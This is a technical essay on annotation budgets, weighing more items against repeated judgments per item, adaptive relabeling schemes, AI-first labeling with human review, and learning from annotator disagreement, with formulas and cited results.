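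$$n = \frac{B}{c_I + k\,c_L}$$

items with k judgments each. When an item costs four times as much as a judgment, collecting three judgments per item instead of one cuts the number of items by only 29%, compared with two thirds when items are free.

### The break-even price for training

At q = 0.7, a single label is worth 0.16 clean labels by the square rule, and a majority vote of three is worth 0.32, or 2.016 times as much. Three judgments per item are therefore the better buy if an item with three judgments costs less than 2.016 times as much as an item with one. Writing c for the price of an item measured in judgments, the condition is

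$$\frac{c+3}{c+1} < 2.016,$$

which holds when c is above 0.97. At this accuracy, repeated labeling pays once an item costs about as much as a judgment.

| Accuracy of one judgment (q) | Item price at which three judgments overtake one | Item price at which five overtake three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 21 |

When annotators are accurate, a vote has few errors to correct, so repeated labeling is worthwhile only if items are expensive. Even when annotators are barely better than guessing, three judgments per item beat one only if an item costs more than 0.6 times as much as a judgment. The table fits the 2008 experiments, in which five judgments per item did better than one at q = 0.6 when an item cost as much as three judgments. Repeated labeling would be worthwhile at lower item prices for a learner that memorizes wrong labels.

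### The best number of judgments for an average

A tester often wants to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer a model's answers. Items differ from one another, with variance V_b between their true averages, and judgments of the same item also differ, with variance V_w. The estimate from n items with k judgments each has variance

$$\frac{V_b + V_w/k}{n}.$$

Repeating judgments shrinks only the second term. Substituting the formula for n and multiplying out gives

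$$\frac{1}{B}\left(V_b c_I + V_w c_L + k\,V_b c_L + \frac{V_w c_I}{k}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on k. One rises as k grows and the other falls, and their sum is lowest where they are equal:

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_I}{c_L}\cdot\frac{V_w}{V_b}}.$$

Suppose an item costs $4, a judgment costs $1, V_w is 0.16 and V_b is 0.04. Then k* is √(4 × 4) = 4. With yes-or-no judgments, these variances would arise if about 72% of all answers were "yes" and the share of "yes" answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across items. The table shows what $12,000 would buy.

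| Judgments per item | Items | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 600 | 0.91 |

If items are free, the formula gives k* = 0, but every item needs at least one judgment, so the best choice is k = 1. The lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) also cover this limiting case. Because k must be a whole number, a second judgment per item is worthwhile only if k* is above about 1.4.

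The second judgment brings most of the improvement in the table, and precision changes little between two judgments and eight. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a similar example from medical trials, where a patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The study costs 12,180 with one measurement per patient, 9,120 with two, 8,400 with four, and 9,660 with eight. A rough estimate of k* is therefore good enough.

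A buyer can usually get only rough estimates. Survey statisticians have long used this rule to decide how many households to interview in each village. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong warn in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey* that the costs and variances are uncertain and that the best number differs between survey questions. In their survey in Laos, adding an urban village cost about $95, mostly for travel and for listing the households, and each household cost $24. The best number of households per village ranged from 20, if 1% of the variance lay between villages, to 4, if 25% did.

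A buyer can estimate the variances from an overlap sample. For yes-or-no judgments, V_w is half the rate at which two annotators disagree. The total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "yes" answers, and V_b is the total variance minus V_w.

Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, derives the same rule for studies that compare group averages and restates it in terms of reliability, the share of variance in the averaged judgments that comes from real differences between items. At the best k, reliability equals the share of the budget spent on obtaining items. In the example both are one half, since $4 of every $8 pays for the item. Researchers often require a reliability of at least 0.70 or 0.80, but by this reasoning 0.80 is efficient only if obtaining items takes 80% of the budget.

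The rule also applies to training on separate labels, because the variance of the learned boundary in the previous section, (misfit + noise/k)/n, has the same form. The best k is √(cost ratio × noise/misfit). If the model of the annotators were exactly right, misfit would be zero, and more judgments per item would be better at any positive item price.

Even when items cost money to obtain, measuring each one once is often best. Mathiassen and Bolin (2011), in *Optimizing cost-efficiency in mean exposure assessment*, calculated the best plan for measuring workers' exposure to hazards under 225 combinations of costs and variances. In many of these, the best plan was to measure as many people as possible once each. The main exceptions were cases where recruitment was expensive and people differed little from one another. Their model also allows the price per subject to rise as more are recruited,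 because later recruits can take more persuading. The price of rare items may rise in the same way, for example if a hospital uses up its own scans and has to negotiate for more. Repeated labeling would then become more attractive as the dataset grows.

### Item costs and reading time

Items are expensive when someone has to find them, write them or get permission to use them. If one comment in a thousand contains a coded insult and annotators can find it only by reading, finding each example takes about 1,000 judgments, and two more judgments on it add almost nothing to the cost. A specialist can take hours to write a prompt, and an AI agent may use a lot of computing time to produce one long report. Patient records may need consent and the removal of names. The buyer pays these costs once per item, however many annotators judge it.

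Reading time belongs in c_L because every new annotator has to read the item again. Long documents therefore lower the ratio of item cost to judgment cost, which favors labeling more items. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), students were paid €18.30 an hour to annotate narratives, and the expected time per document was 4 minutes for one task and 10 for another. At that rate, one judgment cost about €1.22 or €3.05, and a second student's judgment would have cost the same again.

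Three recent projects give figures for both kinds of cost. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models' work with that of human professionals on realistic tasks. *MRMR* (2025) tests how well models find relevant material for expert-level questions, and *LexPilot* (2026) tests models on legal consultations in China.

| Project | Preparing an item | One judgment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
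| GDPval | $361 for a professional's work | $86 for an expert review | 4.2 |
| MRMR | 10 minutes to annotate a question | 4 minutes to check it | 2.5 |
| LexPilot | $0.70 to draft a consultation | $0.28 for an expert review | 2.5 |

If these were training items, all three ratios would favor three judgments over one at q = 0.8, but only GDPval's would at q = 0.9, and by a small margin. The GDPval figures are estimates based on median wages. They leave out the cost of writing each task and of the five reviews it received on average.

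A test item can also be used for many models, while each judgment concerns one model's answer. Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models, so the $361 comes to about $52 per model, less than the price of one review. Their experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If this were agreement on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, k* would be about 2.4 for a test of one model and 0.9 for a test of seven. The researchers collected nine comparisons per task for each model, with three graders judging each of three attempts. More tasks with fewer comparisons each would probably have been a better use of the money if the only goal were to estimate an average win rate.

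When AI models write the items, judging them can cost more than generating them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent $15.56 generating about 106,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate responses, and $1,052.67 having a larger model judge each pair 32 times. Generating a pair cost about half as much as judging it once. On average, a single judgment matched the majority of the 32 about 92% of the time, so one judgment per pair would have produced mostly the same labels for about 5% of the cost.

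### One better judgment or several cheap ones

Instead of collecting several cheap judgments on an item, a buyer can pay for one from a better judge, and this is worth more when items are expensive. When items are free, an annotator who is right 95% of the time is worth up to 2.25 times the price of one who is right 80% of the time. If an item costs as much as four cheap judgments, the better annotator is worth up to about five times the cheap price, even when the alternative is a vote of three cheap judgments.

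Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how this choice changes with the budget. They trained the language model Llama-3 8B to answer questions with two possible answers. The good labels were the datasets' correct answers, at an assumed price of $1 each. The cheap labels came from a much smaller model, at an assumed $0.10 each. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first, then on the good labels, which covered different questions.

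Across five datasets, cheap labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, a mix was best at $256 to $512, and good labels alone were best from $1,024. Results averaged over three datasets put the last change slightly later:

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $1,025, only about 4% of the money went to cheap labels. Cheap labels help at first because they are right often enough to teach the model roughly what the task is. After that, more of them add little, and the model needs good labels to improve. The larger Llama-3 70B needed fewer good labels than the 8B model, so for a stronger model, buying only good labels may become the best choice at a smaller budget.

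Mallen and Belrose treated the questions as free. If each question had cost $0.50, a question with a good label would have cost 2.5 times as much as one with a cheap label, rather than ten times as much, and good labels would probably have been the better choice at smaller budgets.

The price gap can also be much wider. Banerjee and colleagues put human preference data at about $1.30 per comparison and AI-generated data at $0.01 to $0.02, so $100 bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 AI-generated ones for training on helpfulness. The AI-generated data did at least as well at every budget they tried for both, up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human data, two of three models passed their best AI-trained versions on helpfulness, but none did on summarization. Mixing the two generally did worse than using the better one alone. This may differ from the earlier result because they mixed the data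 in a single training run instead of using the cheap data first. The two sources also had different prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the judges.

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing that in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. They trained models on the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, labeled either by one expert or by three crowdworkers, who together cost £0.41 per sentence. When the task was to name each topic and the sentiment towards it, a fine-tuned LLaMA model scored 85.6 out of 100 with the crowd's labels and 86.4 with the expert's. When annotators also had to mark the exact words, the scores were 65.5 and 71.5. Crowdworkers often marked too much text, and voting can't reliably correct an error that many of them share. However, the expert revised existing labels instead of starting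 from scratch, and the study gives no price for this work.

For estimating an average, a tester can have a cheap judge rate every item and an expensive one rate a random sample, then use the sample to correct the cheap judge's bias. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate the best share of items to send to the expensive judge:

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{cheap}}}{c_{\text{expensive}}}\cdot\frac{E}{V-E}}.$$

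V is the variance of the expensive judge's ratings, and E is the cheap judge's average squared error in predicting them. If the expensive judge costs 100 times as much as the cheap one and E is 20% of V, the best share of items for the expensive judge to rate is 5%. This plan costs 71% less than using only the expensive judge for the same precision. The formula leaves out the price of obtaining items, which should be added to c_cheap because the tester pays for both the item and the cheap judgment every time. If an item costs as much as an expensive judgment, the best share rises to about 50% and the saving falls to 9%.

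## Which items should get another judgment?

The simplest adaptive rule is to collect two judgments on each item and buy a third only if they differ, which always gives the same label as three votes. Two annotators differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so an item needs

$$2 + 2q(1-q)$$

judgments on average, or 2.32 at q = 0.8. A buyer with 12,000 judgments could cover about 5,170 items instead of 4,000.

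This saving makes repetition worthwhile at lower item prices. The table uses the square rule to show the item price, measured in judgments, above which each of the two versions of the three-vote plan beats single labeling.

| Accuracy of one judgment (q) | Judgments per item under the adaptive rule | Break-even item price, always three votes | Break-even item price, third vote only after a split |
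|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.48 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 2.42 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 2.32 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 2.18 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

All the break-even prices are above zero, so by this rule single labeling is still the better buy when items are free.

Larger votes can stop early too. A vote of five is over once three annotators agree, which takes 3.6 judgments on average at q = 0.8.

Another way to save judgments is to predict which ones the majority will outvote. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk that an annotator will disagree with the eventual majority on an image, and cancel the judgment beforehand if the risk is too high. In simulations on real annotation records from two computer-vision datasets, this removed over 35% of the repeats and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The risk depended mainly on how ambiguous the image was,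 how skilled the annotator was, and how tired she was likely to be at that point in her shift. Some of this saving may be possible without predictions, since stopping a vote of five as soon as three annotators agree saves 27% of the judgments at q = 0.8 and changes no labels.

### Ranking labels by doubt

A buyer with money left after the first round of judgments needs to know which labels are most doubtful. One measure of doubt is the entropy of an item's votes, which is highest when they are evenly split. Sheng and colleagues found that choosing items by entropy improved label quality more slowly in the long run than spreading repeat judgments evenly across items.

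Entropy depends only on the proportions of the vote, so it is the same for 3–2 as for 600–400. At q = 0.6, a 600–400 vote leaves practically no doubt about the answer, but its entropy is still high because the right answer gets only about 60% of the votes. A buyer who chooses items by entropy therefore keeps paying for more judgments on a small group of items. An item with three matching votes has zero entropy and never gets a fourth, although at this accuracy those three votes are wrong 23% of the time.

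Sheng and colleagues replaced entropy with a score that also takes account of the number of votes. Their best procedure works as follows:

1. **Label uncertainty.** Treat the share of annotators who would answer "yes" as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. After p "yes" votes and n "no" votes, this share follows a Beta(p + 1, n + 1) distribution. The score is the probability that the share lies on the other side of one half from the current majority.
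2. **Model uncertainty.** Train ten models on the current labels and average the probabilities they give to "yes". The score is 0.5 if the average is 0.5, and falls to 0 as the average approaches 0 or 1.
3. **Combination.** Multiply the two scores and take the square root.
4. **Purchase.** Buy two more judgments on the items with the highest combined scores, then update the scores and repeat.

For a 3–1 vote, label uncertainty equals the chance of getting at least four heads in five fair coin tosses, which is 6/32, or 0.19. For a 3–2 vote, it is the chance of at least four heads in six tosses, which is 22/64, or 0.34. For a 600–400 vote, it is less than one in a billion.

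The models can change which item comes first. Suppose their average probability of "yes" is 0.9 for the item with the 3–2 vote and 0.6 for the item with the 3–1 vote. The combined scores are then 0.19 and 0.27, so the 3–1 item gets the next judgments.

Sheng and colleagues compared these scores in simulations with q = 0.6, starting with three judgments on every item. Ipeirotis and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight of the datasets, measuring how often a classifier ranked a positive item above a negative one.

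| How the extra judgments were allocated | Accuracy, 12 datasets (Sheng and colleagues) | Ranking score, 8 datasets (Ipeirotis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 73.65% | 0.770 |
| By label uncertainty | 76.35% | 0.789 |
| By model uncertainty | 78.77% | 0.809 |
| By both | 79.46% | 0.823 |

On every dataset in both studies, the combined score did better than giving every item the same number of labels. Model uncertainty alone was less reliable, and it did slightly worse than equal labeling on two datasets in the first study.

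Ipeirotis and colleagues explain that the models help because a wrong label makes its neighborhood harder to model, so predictions there become uncertain. They tested this by scoring each item with models that hadn't trained on it, and then with models trained on perfect labels. Both versions were much less effective, which suggests that the original gains came from finding wrong labels rather than from focusing on difficult items.

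They also improved the label score for data where one answer is rare. In one of their medical datasets, only about 6% of items are positive, so their formula gives an item with three "positive" votes and one "negative" vote only a 14% chance of being positive. The new score produced cleaner labels on unbalanced data, but its average ranking score was the same as the old one's, 0.789.

Choosing items at random, weighted toward the most doubtful, did worse than always choosing the most doubtful items first. Most items had low doubt scores, but there were so many of them that together they received a large share of the randomly assigned judgments.

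All these gains are relative to spreading repeat judgments evenly across a fixed set of items, in simulations where labeling errors were independent. The rules did not include the option of labeling a new item instead, and Ipeirotis and colleagues left that choice to future work.

### A new item or another judgment

In active learning, a classifier trained on the labels so far helps choose the next item to label, usually the one whose prediction is least certain. *Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) extended this to choosing between labeling new items and relabeling old ones. If the usual method is simply allowed to pick labeled items too, it can keep picking the same one. The least certain prediction may be for an item near the decision boundary whose label is already correct. Another judgment confirms the label, the classifier doesn't change, and the method picks that item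 again.

Their main solution, impact sampling, looks for the judgment that could change the classifier most:

1. Train a classifier on the current labels.
2. For each candidate item, retrain it twice, once as if the item's label were "yes" and once as if it were "no".
3. Measure the share of predictions on other items that changes in each case.
4. For an item that already has judgments, use the larger share as its impact. For a new item, average the two shares according to how likely each answer is.
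5. Buy a judgment on the candidate with the greatest impact.

One judgment often can't reverse a majority. If an item has two "yes" votes, it takes three "no" votes to change its label. The algorithm therefore divides the impact of that change by three.

Lin and colleagues tested impact sampling on 250 artificial datasets with 90 features, a budget of 1,000 judgments and q = 0.75. It produced a significantly more accurate logistic regression than active learning without repeats. With ten features, all the methods did about equally well. This fits their 2014 finding that repetition helps logistic regression more when there are many features.

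Results with real annotators were mixed. Impact sampling was significantly better on 2,000 sentences that workers had checked for statements about where someone was born. On 3,937 galaxy images labeled by volunteers, its advantage was not statistically significant. Impact sampling also took over seven hours to choose 1,000 judgments on the sentences, compared with 210 seconds for ordinary active learning. That was about 26 seconds per judgment for impact sampling, roughly as long as a worker would need to label a sentence. For problems too large for impact sampling, Lin and colleagues recommend active learning without repeats.

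*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) takes less computation and scores unlabeled and labeled items on the same scale. It averages several estimates of the probability that an item's current best label is correct. One comes from the classifier, one from each annotator who judged the item, and one is a neutral guess that gives every class the same probability. An unlabeled item has only the classifier's estimate and the neutral guess. The items with the lowest scores get the next judgments, at most one each per round.

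Suppose there are two classes, the classifier gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9, and annotators match the best label 80% of the time. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Item | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment, against the classifier | (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.53 |
| New item | (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.70 |
| One judgment, matching the classifier | (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.73 |

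The item with the contradicted label therefore gets a second judgment before the new item gets its first, and the one with the confirmed label comes last. In practice the weights vary, because ActiveLab estimates how reliable the classifier and each annotator are.

Goh and Mueller compared ActiveLab with active learning that never repeats a judgment, using a robot-navigation dataset with simulated annotators. ActiveLab did at least as well at every noise level, and its advantage grew with the noise. They conclude that repeated judgments appear vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. But the two methods also scored new items differently, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. The classifier combined many decision trees, a type that had benefited from repetition in earlier simulations, and only 1,500 new items were available.

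Cleanlab, where Goh and Mueller developed the method, reports in *Effectively Annotate Text Data for Transformers via Active Learning + Re-labeling* that the method reached 90% accuracy with 35% of the labeling cost of standard training. That figure combines the benefits of choosing informative texts and repeating judgments.

Relabeling may be especially useful in active learning because it selects influential items, where a wrong label does more damage. In a pilot test in *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026), active learning with noisy labels did worse than labeling items at random. Spending 20% of the budget on rechecking randomly chosen labels improved active learning but made little difference to random selection. Forhad and Shi then developed a way to target the labels most likely to be wrong. They argue that the same annotator can do the rechecking, though that won't correct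 mistakes she makes consistently.

### A confidence threshold

If the buyer knows how accurate each annotator is, she can keep buying judgments on an item until its label is probably correct. Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, multiply the annotators' probabilities as Dawid and Skene do, but take each annotator's accuracy from a test on items with known answers. They stop collecting judgments on an item when the probability of its leading answer passes a threshold, or when it has five judgments. At a threshold of 99%, two matching judgments are enough from annotators who are 95% accurate, but not from annotators who are 90% accurate.

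Kumar and colleagues simulated a budget of 15,000 judgments. The table compares the threshold rule with five votes on every item.

| Annotator accuracy | Rule | Judgments per item | Items labeled | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | Five votes | 5 | 3,000 | 0.86% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | Threshold | 2.75 | 4,517 | 0.83% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Five votes | 5 | 3,000 | 10.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Threshold | 4.07 | 3,690 | 9.3% |

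The figures in the second row aren't quite consistent, because 4,517 items at 2.75 judgments each would use only about 12,400 judgments. The gain in items is at least 51% if the item count is right, and about 82% if the average number of judgments is right. With weaker annotators the gain is 23%, because most items need four or five judgments to reach the threshold.

In another simulation, the buyer had 5,000 items and 15,000 judgments, and always bought the next judgment for the item whose label was least certain. With the better annotators, only 0.29% of the final labels were wrong. Three votes on every item would leave about 2.8% wrong, by the majority-vote formula. The simulation is close to the best case for an adaptive rule, because the simulated annotators erred independently and were equally accurate on every item.

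Cleaner labels didn't always produce a better classifier. Kumar and colleagues also trained an image model on video frames of someone drilling a wooden block, again with simulated annotators. The threshold rule helped when the budget was small and the annotators were accurate. Its advantage disappeared when annotators were less accurate, or when the budget was large enough for five votes on most of the 1,050 images. They didn't compare the rule with collecting one judgment per image.

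### When an AI model judges first

An AI model can label every item cheaply, leaving the budget for human work to be spent on checking its labels. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a second model estimates the probability that each of the first model's labels is wrong, and people review the most likely errors until the budget runs out. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes the more common approach, in which people review the labels with the lowest confidence scores, and cites an earlier study that cut costs by 50% to 96% this way.

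The same paper warns that annotators who see a model's label tend to defer to it, which makes their judgment a poor second opinion. Its method instead sends items to human reviewers when independent models disagree, and shows the reviewers both answers. A buyer could also hide the models' answers from the reviewers.

However, disagreement between models is not a reliable sign of error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from 13 models and found that the models disagreed much more on texts that people also disagreed about. Asking another person to label those texts will often produce another defensible answer rather than a correction.

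A model can also be wrong when its confidence is high. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) compared LLaMA-3's labels on three hate-speech datasets with existing human labels. Among labels with a confidence of at least 0.85, the share that disagreed with the human labels was 7.3% on one dataset, 24.2% on another and 35.2% on the third. Some of these may be defensible readings, but reviewing only low-confidence labels would miss all of them. Adding the confident labels to 200 human labels still improved a classifier, raising its average ranking score from 0.765 to 0.865.

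### Ambiguous items, hidden errors and skewed statistics

Adaptive rules usually assume that more judgments will eventually reveal a correct answer. If annotators are evenly divided on an item, its Beta score stays at about 0.25 on average however many judgments it gets. That is the same score as an item with a single vote, so the divided item remains a candidate for more judgments. ActiveLab can have the same problem. In the example above, an item with votes split 60–40 scores 0.60 after five judgments and 0.57 after fifty, so it always has priority over a new item at 0.70.

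With a confidence threshold, the buyer eventually stops collecting judgments even on an item that evenly divides annotators, but the calculated confidence is then misleading. If the buyer assumes q = 0.8 and wants 98% confidence, one answer has to lead by three votes. An ordinary item reaches that lead after about 4.8 judgments on average. An evenly divided item takes nine on average, and its label then has a calculated confidence of 98.5% even though chance alone decided which answer won. A cap on judgments per item limits the waste, and items that reach the cap are worth setting aside as possibly ambiguous.

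If the buyer wants a model to predict how people disagree, some contested items deserve more judgments. In *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) choose items where the model's uncertainty differs most from the expected disagreement among annotators. They don't prioritize a contested item if the model already predicts the disagreement. They estimate the expected disagreement with a second model, trained on a small number of items with several judgments each. Their method needed at least 24% fewer judgments on average than choosing items at random. Ordinary uncertainty-based active learning did worse than random choice on tasks with a lot of disagreement.

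Rechecking only the items annotators disagree on misses the errors they share. Under the two-then-three rule at q = 0.8, the first two annotators make the same mistake on 4% of items, which therefore never get a third judgment. These items account for more than a third of the wrong labels. Shared misconceptions make such cases more common, and a classifier that has learned the misconception may predict the same wrong label. Rechecking a random sample of unflagged labels is a simple way to estimate how many errors remain, though the estimate leaves out errors caused by shared misconceptions.

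Uneven repetition also distorts agreement statistics. Under the two-then-three rule, an item gets a third judgment only when the first two disagree. At q = 0.8, counting all pairs of judgments gives an agreement rate of 61% instead of the true 68%. Using only the first two judgments on each item gives the right figure. The bias is worse when a rule rechecks only suspicious labels. If half of those labels are wrong, a second annotator who is right 80% of the time will agree with them 50% of the time, and both annotators will seem to be guessing. Goh and Mueller estimate reliability only from items with more than one judgment, so this could bias their weights as contested items accumulate. Canceling judgments that are likely to dissent, as Liao and colleagues do, instead makes annotators appear to agree more than they do.

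A buyer can avoid these biases by calculating agreement only on a random overlap sample, or by giving every item a known chance of being checked. With known chances, the buyer can correct for uneven checking by counting a checked item that had a one-in-ten chance as ten items. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses known chances to check AI judgments against human ones. It keeps the rate of checking within a long-run budget and stops when the estimate is precise enough.

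Training on each judgment separately needs a similar correction. If a contested comment has seven judgments and a clear one has two, the contested comment counts three and a half times as much in the training loss. Dividing each judgment's weight by the number of judgments on its item gives both comments the same total weight.

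## What if annotators disagree because the item is ambiguous?

*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a dialogue about moving freight by rail. One speaker asks the other to hook up an engine to the boxcar at Elmira and "send it to Corning". "It" could mean the engine or the boxcar, and careful readers disagree about which. More judgments can show how readers split between the two readings, though they can't settle what the speaker meant. Whether this is worth paying for depends on how many judgments it takes and whether a model could learn the same thing more cheaply from other items.

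### How many votes it takes to see a split

When each item gets only one label, every item looks unanimous. The label alone doesn't show whether the annotator made a slip, gave an obvious answer or chose between two defensible ones.

Suppose a share p of all potential annotators would give a certain answer. If k of them judge the item, the share of votes for that answer has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

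| Votes per item | Standard error, 50–50 split | Standard error, 90–10 split | Chance that the 10% view appears at all | Items that 12,000 judgments cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 10% | 12,000 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 41% | 2,400 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 88% | 600 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | over 99.9% | 120 |

Halving the error in the estimate of how annotators split on an item takes four times as many votes. With five votes, an item that divides annotators evenly still comes out 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time, so it is easy to mistake for a clear one. Uma and colleagues cite research on ambiguous pronouns in which the ambiguity began to show up as disagreement only once each item had at least five judgments.

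Measuring how divided people are across a whole dataset is much cheaper than measuring it for each item. If a fraction p of annotators would choose one of two labels for an item, two random annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Two votes on each of a few hundred items therefore give a good estimate of the average disagreement, though they are too few to estimate it for any one item.

### What a model can learn from single votes

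A model may not need many votes on any one item. If it is trained on single votes with cross-entropy (the logistic loss extended to any number of answers), it can learn the average split over similar items. For example, if 60% of people would call each of 1,000 similar sarcastic comments toxic, one vote on each comment is enough, taken together, to estimate that share with a standard error of 0.015.

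Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested a version of this idea on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images with about 50 labels each. At the start of each pass through the data, they drew one vote at random for every image and trained on it as if it were the only label. On average, this gives the same training loss as using the full vote shares. After 200 passes, the loss on new images was also similar, at 0.505 with single random votes and 0.510 with vote shares, compared with 0.728 for a network trained on majority labels.

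However, the network saw a fresh vote on every pass, which a buyer with one label per image can't provide. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the same vote for 5, 10 or 50 passes before drawing another, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. Even at 50 passes, each image still supplied four draws in total. The loss probably rose because the network had time to memorize each vote. If so, a network can learn the split from single votes only if it averages over similar items instead of memorizing each item's vote.

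With only one vote per comment, it's also unclear what a prediction of 0.6 means. It could mean that each comment with that score divides people 60–40, or that 60% of them are plainly toxic and the rest plainly harmless, but the model can't separate them. A second vote on a sample of these comments would distinguish the two cases, because pairs of annotators would disagree on 48% of the comments in the first case and on none in the second.

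### Training on vote shares

Two datasets made it practical to study soft labels built from many votes. CIFAR-10H, released in 2019, contains 511,400 judgments of 10,000 images, and training on its vote shares made image classifiers more robust and better calibrated. ChaosNLI, released in 2020, has 100 judgments for each sentence pair. Its creators chose pairs on which the original annotators had not agreed strongly. Weber-Genzel and colleagues note that the disagreement persisted for most of these pairs with more judgments.

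Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, show one of these pairs. The first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second describes a woman listening to music. Three of the five original annotators answered that the first sentence makes the second true, but 93 of the 100 later annotators answered that the second could be true or false. If only 7% of people held the first view, at least three out of five would choose it about 0.3% of the time. Selecting pairs with low agreement makes such flukes more common in the dataset, but the two groups may also have understood the task differently. Collecting more votes from one group gives a more precise estimate of how that group divides, but it doesn't show whether another group would divide the same way.

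Uma and colleagues compared training methods on six datasets, covering tasks from labeling parts of speech to classifying images. Where each item had many judgments from accurate annotators, training on vote shares worked better than training on merged labels or even experts' labels, both when they scored models against the experts' answers and when they scored them against the spread of annotators' answers. On the other datasets, combining expert labels with vote shares generally gave the best match with the experts' answers.

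CIFAR-10H has 51 judgments per image from annotators who are 95% accurate on average, while LabelMe, a set of photographs of places, has about 2.5 per image from annotators who are 69% accurate. But some of LabelMe's "errors" are defensible. For example, two of the three annotators chose "tall building" for a photograph officially labeled "inside city".

### Predicting each annotator's answer

A vote share of one half could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half of the annotators always object to jokes about religion and the other half never do. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes methods that keep this distinction by treating each annotator's answers as a separate prediction task. The network typically has shared layers that process the text and a small output layer for each annotator, trained on the items she judged. Averaging the predicted answers gives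 an estimate of the split.

These methods need many judgments from each person, which many datasets lack. After filtering, two of the datasets in Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), *Who and What?*, average about 50 and 13 judgments per annotator. The evidence is mixed on whether traits such as age or gender can substitute for the missing judgments. Maurer and colleagues analyzed these two datasets, which cover offensive comments and hate speech, and found no trait with a clear effect of its own. Most of the clear effects came from the wording, such as the number of hateful words, but some traits mattered in combination with wording. In the data on offensive comments, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and the effect of naming people differed by gender.

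The analysis gave each annotator an individual baseline, so it shows only that the recorded traits explained little of how annotators differed, not that annotators are interchangeable. In a case study by Chew and colleagues, disagreement came largely from stable individual tendencies, and some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other. An annotator's past answers therefore probably predict her next one better than her demographic group does.

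### Ten votes on a few items

Zhang and colleagues asked whether a buyer should spend a small part of a fixed budget on collecting many labels for a few items. They compared two ways to use 150,000 labels to train a language model on sentence pairs. One plan was to label 150,000 different pairs once each. The other was to label 145,000 pairs once each and another 500 pairs ten times each.

They tested the models on 500 other ChaosNLI pairs. The table's measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities q with the human shares h:

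$$\sum_j h_j \ln\frac{h_j}{q_j}.$$

It is zero for a perfect match.

| Training plan | KL divergence | Matches majority of 100 new votes | Matches original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 single labels | 0.572 | 57.8% | 62.8% |
| Single labels shuffled together with 500 ten-vote pairs | 0.370 | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| Single labels first, then the 500 ten-vote pairs | 0.216 | 64.6% | 63.8% |

The comparison that makes the uneven plan look very good is biased in its favor. The single labels came from the original training data, while the ten-vote pairs came from ChaosNLI, like the test pairs. The model was therefore trained last on the same kind of item as in the test, judged by the same pool of annotators. A fairer comparison would have ended training with single votes on ChaosNLI pairs.

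With only 1,000 labels, the advantage of repeated labeling was much smaller. Two votes on each of 500 pairs gave a KL divergence of 0.453, compared with 0.467 for one vote on each of 1,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between 5, 10 and 20 votes per item.

Much of the improvement in fit did not require training on repeated labels. In a related test, a model trained on single labels had a KL divergence of 0.799. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.324, and further training on multi-vote pairs reduced it to 0.180. Scaling accounted for about three quarters of the total reduction, but Zhang and colleagues needed to know how divided people were on average to set the temperature.

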